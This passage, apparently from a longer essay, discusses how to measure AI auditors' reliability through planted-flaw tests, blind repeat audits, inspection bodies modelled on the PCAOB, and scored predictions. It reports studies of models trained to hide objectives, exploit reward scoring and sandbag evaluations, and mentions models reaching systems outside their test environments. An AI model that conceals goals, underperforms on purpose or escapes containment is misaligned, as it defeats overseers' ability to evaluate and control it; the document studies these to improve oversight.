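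Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made it unrealistically clear when an adviser was lying. Koch and Schmidt, for example, told their advisers the true value within a very narrow range, so a suggestion outside it was an obvious lie. Real advisers are often biased without knowing it, and their errors are hard to prove. This objection fits AI auditors well, since they can also be lenient in good faith. But Cain is defending his own findings, and an auditor with a public record has far more to lose than a student who gives anonymous advice about coins.

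Who delivers the warning also matters. In experiments by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, advisers recommended a lottery that was plainly worse for the chooser. When the adviser disclosed the conflict of interest in person, 84% of people followed the advice, although they trusted it less, apparently because refusing felt rude or would have cost the adviser money. When someone else disclosed the conflict, 52% followed the advice. A hospital manager reading an audit at her desk should feel little of this pressure, but she might feel it in a meeting with the auditor.

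Experts can also ignore disclosures. *Conflict of Interest Disclosures Don't Alter the Recommendations of Peer Reviewers* (Maderer, 2019) describes a study in which telling journal reviewers about authors' conflicts of interest did not change their evaluations. But Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could avoid a conflict often did so when they knew they would have to disclose it. Requiring auditors to publish their fees might therefore do more good by discouraging some of them from taking developers' money than by warning readers.

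None of these experiments tested a statement of what an audit covered. A disclosure such as "The developer paid us" leaves readers to guess how much the payment changed the result, and estimators in the house experiment guessed too low. A statement such as "We did not test conversations longer than an hour" is easier to act on, because a buyer can test longer conversations herself. Cain expects disclosure to help people who know how much to discount, such as institutional investors. That suggests regulators and large buyers would gain more from a detailed audit statement than the public would.

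Auditors might still respond as the advisers did. An evaluator who has written "limited assurance" at the top of her report could feel free to do a less thorough audit because she has warned her readers. Fixed minimum standards for each level would make this harder. If level 1 required at least three weeks of testing, an evaluator couldn't give that label to a four-day test.

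## Testing auditors against known answers and later events

The sample audit statement included an estimated detection rate of about 60% for the auditor, with a note that nobody had measured it. Without a measured rate, a hospital or regulator cannot work out how much a pass should reassure it. Those who rely on the audit could replace the guess with evidence by giving the auditor a model with a known flaw, having another team repeat the audit without seeing the first result, inspecting the auditor's files, or comparing old conclusions with what happened later.

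### Planting a known flaw

Researchers can test auditors by deliberately training a flaw into a model and seeing whether the auditors find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model the aim of exploiting weaknesses in the way its answers were scored, and trained it to conceal that aim. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong, and three found the hidden aim, according to *AuditBench* (2026) by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues.

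Three of the four teams detected the flaw, a rate of 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%. In the running example, where 20% of models have the flaw, a model that passed would still have an 18% chance of being flawed if the true detection rate were at the bottom of that range, and about a 0.2% chance if it were at the top. All four teams also examined the same model, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would detect a different flaw.

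Uncertainty about an auditor's detection rate shrinks slowly as trials are added. An auditor that catches 12 of 20 planted flaws could have a true detection rate anywhere from 36% to 81%, and estimating the rate to within ten percentage points either way would take nearly 100 flaws. An auditor that claims to catch at least 90% of flaws would have to find 29 in a row to support the claim with 95% confidence.

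AuditBench is a much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The auditor, an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each time, it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

With only an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58%. Some tools that gave the agent access to the target's internal workings lowered its success rate. One was meant to make the target more honest, but the target often reported faults it did not have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

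How the researchers planted a behaviour affected the agent's success rate more than most of the tools did. Averaged across tools, that rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Anyone who tested an auditor only on the easiest group would trust it too much on harder models.

These figures aren't detection rates for human auditors, or for the stronger AI agents available in late 2026. Allowing ten guesses is generous, and the hundreds of runs provide evidence about only 14 behaviours. Because every model had a planted behaviour, the test could not measure how often the agent would report a problem in a sound model.

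### Adding sound models to the test

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do, for example by scoring badly on purpose in a test for dangerous abilities. One team of researchers, several of them from Britain's AI Security Institute, prepared five models, and another team had to say which were sandbagging. The first team included models that were not sandbagging, because otherwise an auditor could get a perfect score by failing every model.

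After 160 person-hours, the investigators had classified one of the five models correctly. They identified one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

The investigators' opponents were trying to fool them, as a dishonest developer might, so the result is a poor guide to how well the investigators would find an accidental flaw. Taylor and colleagues also say that one team and ten models, including five from a practice round, are too few to estimate a detection rate. But without the harmless models, the first result would have looked like a 50% detection rate, and nobody would have learned that the team's accusations were worthless.

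### Are planted flaws easier to find?

Planted flaws are probably easier to find than natural ones in some ways. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model for one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of its internal workings, whereas a flaw that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out. Auditors in these tests also usually know that something may be wrong. Finally, people can plant only flaws they have thought of, and auditors have probably thought of the same ones.

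If an auditor catches 60% of planted flaws but only 30% of natural ones, a pass in the running example leaves a 16% chance of a flaw, but someone who relied on the 60% figure would estimate 10%.

The error can also go the other way. Taylor and colleagues note that a model trained directly to underperform doesn't have to write out its strategy, so investigators cannot catch it by reading its reasoning. A model that reasoned its way to underperforming might leave written evidence of doing so.

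Researchers can also be wrong about what they planted. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that standard training of this kind changes a model's behavior but not its beliefs. A model trained to give a false answer may be giving it by reflex, so a tool that doesn't flag the answer hasn't necessarily missed a lie. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding that the way researchers train test models strongly and unpredictably affects the results of tools for studying models' internal workings.

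Planted flaws are therefore better for comparing auditors, or for exposing a very bad one, than for putting an exact percentage in an audit report. A fair test would use many kinds of flaw, planted in several ways, and the flaws would have to stay secret so that auditors couldn't practise on them.

### Repeating an audit blind

There is no complete list of natural flaws to check an auditor against, but a second auditor's findings can serve as a partial list. Suppose two teams separately audit the same 100 models. The first team finds a serious flaw in 12 models and the second in 10, and the developers confirm all of these findings. Six models appear on both lists. The first team caught six of the 10 flawed models that the second team found, which suggests a detection rate of 60%. By the same reasoning, the second team's rate is 50%, since it caught six of the first team's 12. If those 12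 are 60% of all the flawed models, there are about 20 in total. Together the teams found 16, so both missed about four.

Ecologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It assumes the teams work independently, and if they share blind spots, both look better than they are. If another 20 models had flaws too subtle for either team, the first team's true rate would be 12 out of 40, or 30%, but the two lists would be the same. Small numbers make this estimate imprecise too, since six out of ten is compatible with a rate anywhere from 26% to 88%.

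Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) recommends several independent audits that use methods as uncorrelated as possible, because each may catch what the others miss. Using different methods would also make the overlap between two audits' findings a better basis for estimating what both missed. A team repeating an audit should therefore choose its own tests, and it should not know the first team's conclusion. The first team should not know which of its audits will be repeated, because it could take more care over those.

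The back-checks in Gujarat had to happen within weeks, before a plant's pollution changed. An AI developer, however, can keep an exact copy of the audited model and its safeguards, so a team with better methods could audit the same copy a year later and find what the first team missed.

### How the United States inspects its accounting auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal, inspects firms that audit public companies. It inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and most others at least once every three years. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers for parts of each one and question the staff who did the work. They record a "Part I.A deficiency" when they conclude that the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion on the company's accounts. Those accounts may still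 have been correct, so the deficiency rate does not measure how often auditors missed a false figure.

In 2025 the inspectors examined parts of 780 audits at 143 firms. Jha (2026) gives the results in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*.

| Firms | Deficient in 2024 | Deficient in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| The four largest US firms | 20% | 8% |
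| US firms outside the global networks, over 100 public clients | 52% | 18% |
| US firms outside the global networks, 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky, for example because the company is in trouble or its accounts are complicated, so the 23% deficiency rate may not hold for all audits. A firm might do 100 complicated audits, 40% of them deficient, and 900 simple ones, 5% of them deficient, for an overall rate of 8.5%. If inspectors looked at 40 of the complicated audits and ten of the simple ones, they would find a rate of about 33%. The rate they find can also change from one year to the next because they chose audits differently.

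So it is hard to say why the rate fell so far in 2025. Audits may have improved. CPAB (2026), the Canadian regulator, also reported a fall, from significant findings in 34% of files in 2023 to 23% in 2025. But the PCAOB's inspectors may also have become more lenient and so reported fewer deficiencies. The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025* (2026) counts 39 enforcement actions against auditors by the PCAOB and the SEC in 2025, down from 58 in 2024, and links the fall partly to changes of leadership. There is no direct evidence that inspections became more lenient, and Jha quotes the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, as saying that the board is still working out what produced the results.

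On 30 September 2026, the federal district court in Washington ruled for the board in *Doe v. PCAOB*, which arose from disciplinary proceedings against two anonymous auditors (Plotnick, 2026, *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win*). The board keeps its disciplinary powers for now, although district court rulings on constitutional questions are seldom final. In June, an appeals court had agreed that a man challenging the board's constitutionality must reveal his name (Price, 2026, *DC Circ. Says PCAOB Challenger Must Reveal His Name*).

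### An inspector for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a similar body for AI, a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would give final approval to the nonprofit's standards. In the meantime, they want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for published assessments of how good audits are.

Inspectors could use an AI auditor's files to check whether the auditor ran the tests it described, whether a person read the transcripts, and whether a confident sentence in the report rests on an attestation. There are so few frontier audits that inspectors might be able to check every one, which would avoid the mistake of treating results from a risk-based sample as typical of all audits.

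An audit file contains no trace of a flaw that nobody tested for. An auditor could do all the planned work, document it perfectly and still detect only 10% of flaws. Accounting inspectors can at least compare a file with detailed standards for what counts as enough evidence, but AI auditors have few such standards. Even in accounting, Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026) reports that one board member invited views on whether the PCAOB should adopt a formal definition of audit quality. An AI inspectorate should therefore run planted-flaw tests and blind repeats as well as reading files.

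An AI inspectorate would also need funding that auditors and developers could not threaten to withdraw. The PCAOB gets most of its funding from a compulsory fee on public companies and brokers, so no company can punish it by refusing to pay. But the SEC must approve the PCAOB's budget each year, and cut it by 9.4% for 2026, to $362.1 million, according to the SEC (2026). An AI inspectorate funded this way would be fairly safe from pressure by companies but exposed to changes of government.

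Some of the Partnership on AI's recommendations would help such a body. The most useful may be that auditors consider contract terms giving their overseers access to client information. Without these terms, a developer's confidentiality agreement could keep inspectors from reading the files they most need. The Partnership also recommends regular checks of auditors' competence, which could easily include planted flaws, and channels for whistleblowers, who may know about skipped work that doesn't show in the files.

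Its suggestion of peer review is weaker. American accounting firms reviewed one another before the PCAOB existed, and Arthur Andersen passed a review by Deloitte around the time that Enron collapsed. There are so few AI evaluators that a reviewer would often be judging a friend, a competitor or a possible future employer. The Partnership also wants auditors to carry professional indemnity insurance once the market is mature enough. Insurance would help to compensate people harmed by a bad audit, but insurers would also struggle to judge how often an auditor misses flaws.

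### Scoring auditors' predictions

Auditors could also register predictions with a third party so that other people can check them. An auditor might, for example, give a 10% chance that someone will demonstrate a way past the audited safeguards within six months. Each prediction would specify the model version, the deadline and who decides whether the event has happened. Auditors would have to register a prediction for every audit, so that they could not publish only the successful ones.

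The Brier score is a simple way to mark such predictions. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. In this example, three auditors make predictions about the same four models, and only model D's safeguards fail.

| Auditor | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Brier score |
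|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminating | 10% | 10% | 10% | 60% | 0.05 |
| Same answer every time | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.19 |
| Always reassuring | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.25 |

The reassuring auditor was closest to the truth on three models but came last because it was confidently wrong about the fourth. The auditor who always said 25% matched the overall frequency exactly, but did not help buyers choose between models.

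An auditor gets the best expected score by stating what she believes. If she thinks the chance of failure is 20% and says so, she can expect a score of 0.16, where lower is better. If she says 5% to please the developer, she can expect about 0.18. The difference is small for one audit, so the scores would need to affect her accreditation or future work over many audits.

Four predictions are far too few to rank real auditors. Comparisons are also fair only when auditors assess the same models or equally difficult ones, because an auditor with easy clients will score well. An auditor who warns of a flaw may also prompt the developer to fix it, making her correct warning look like a false alarm, so judges should test a saved copy of the version she audited. Planted flaws avoid most of these problems because whoever planted them already knows the answers. Taylor and colleagues' investigators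 had to state how confident they were about each model, so researchers could score such a test on the day it ended.

### Why disasters are poor teachers

Scored predictions work badly for the events people fear most. Suppose each model approved by a careless auditor has a 1% chance a year of causing a disaster, and each model approved by a careful auditor has a 0.1% chance. If each auditor has ten approved models in use, the careless auditor has a 37% chance of going ten years without a disaster, compared with 90% for the careful one. The careful auditor is therefore only about two and a half times as likely to have a decade without a disaster, even though its models are ten times safer.

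The Brier score barely distinguishes a 1% predicted chance of disaster from a 0.1% one. If no disaster happens, the first prediction scores 0.0001 and the second scores 0.000001. The scores from a few ordinary predictions would far outweigh that difference.

More frequent events could give auditors feedback sooner. For safeguards, a useful event is an outsider demonstrating a serious jailbreak in the audited version. For isolation, it might be a model reaching a system outside its test environment, as happened in the 2026 incidents, even if it did no damage. For monitoring, the developer could stage harmless violations and count how many the monitors flag. Auditors could list a few such events in their reports in advance, so that they couldn't later dismiss an awkward incident as irrelevant.

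Smaller incidents can test an auditor's predictions about disasters only if the two are related, which can be hard to establish. A model that often gives rude answers is not necessarily more likely to help someone make a weapon. Reports of near misses also depend on monitoring, so a developer that monitors well may report more of them than a careless one. It would be better to compare the auditor's predictions with the results of tests that an outsider runs in the same way at every company.

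Past audits can help test an auditor even if it made no predictions. Suppose an auditor examined 40 models and found serious flaws in six, which the developers fixed. Later incidents then exposed serious flaws in four of the models it had passed. Counting only the incidents would suggest that the auditor caught nothing, because the flaws it caught were fixed before they could cause any. Counting the fixed flaws as well shows that the auditor caught serious flaws in six of the ten models known to have had them. That 60% is probably too high, since other missed flaws may not have come to light yet. The comparison should also leave out incidents that the audit didn't cover, such as a model hacking into a company when the auditor tested only for biological risks.

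### Users who check the checker

Measuring auditors improves their work only if somebody acts on the results. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) used evolutionary game theory to study this in *Trust AI Regulation?*. In their model, users decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to build it safely, and regulators, which can include private audit firms, decide whether to enforce the rules properly. People in each group tend to copy others who are doing better.

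Regulators receive funding worth 4 units when users adopt the system. In one version of the model, users decide without knowing how good the regulator is. In another, "discerning" users adopt only if the regulator has a good reputation. When developers build safely, a regulator's payoffs are as follows.

| What the regulator does | Users don't know its record | Discerning users |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts corners | 4 | 0 |
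| Enforces properly, at a cost of 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Enforces properly, at a cost of 5 | −1 | −1 |

If users don't know a regulator's record, the regulator always does better by cutting corners, and developers then have no reason to build safely. Discerning users reverse this when enforcement is cheap, because a regulator that cuts corners loses its funding. When enforcement costs 5, even a good reputation doesn't bring in enough money to pay for it. Discerning users then refuse to adopt the system, which can leave them worse off than trusting users if it would have benefited them even without proper safety work.

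The model makes the strong assumptions that everyone can see the regulator's reputation, that this reputation is accurate, and that users cannot choose between rival AI systems. It also assumes that users themselves suffer the harm from an unsafe system, which gives them a reason to be careful. In reality, many of the people at risk from a dangerous AI system never chose to use it. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that their model simplifies the choices people face, and they call for tests of its predictions against real behaviour. They also suggest that evaluators register their planned experiments in advance, to help show that the evaluators would probably find a dangerous ability if it existed.

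*Trust or Check?* (2026) models trust as checking less often, and finds that users can calibrate their trust only if checking is easy. Otherwise, AI companies can shift growing risks onto users. For a hospital, consulting a published table of detection rates would be much easier than trying to repeat an audit.

Something like this already happens in accounting. A public company's audit committee, the directors who oversee its auditor, can read the PCAOB's inspection reports. Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* describes interviews with more than 250 audit committee chairs, who said the reports remained important in judging auditors. They found it particularly useful to track a firm's deficiencies over time and compare them with those of its rivals.

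If auditors' detection rates were published, an AI developer that wanted an easy pass could choose an auditor with a low rate. Publishing the rates would reward good auditors only if hospitals, insurers and regulators refused to rely on the bad ones, or if someone other than the developer chose the auditor.
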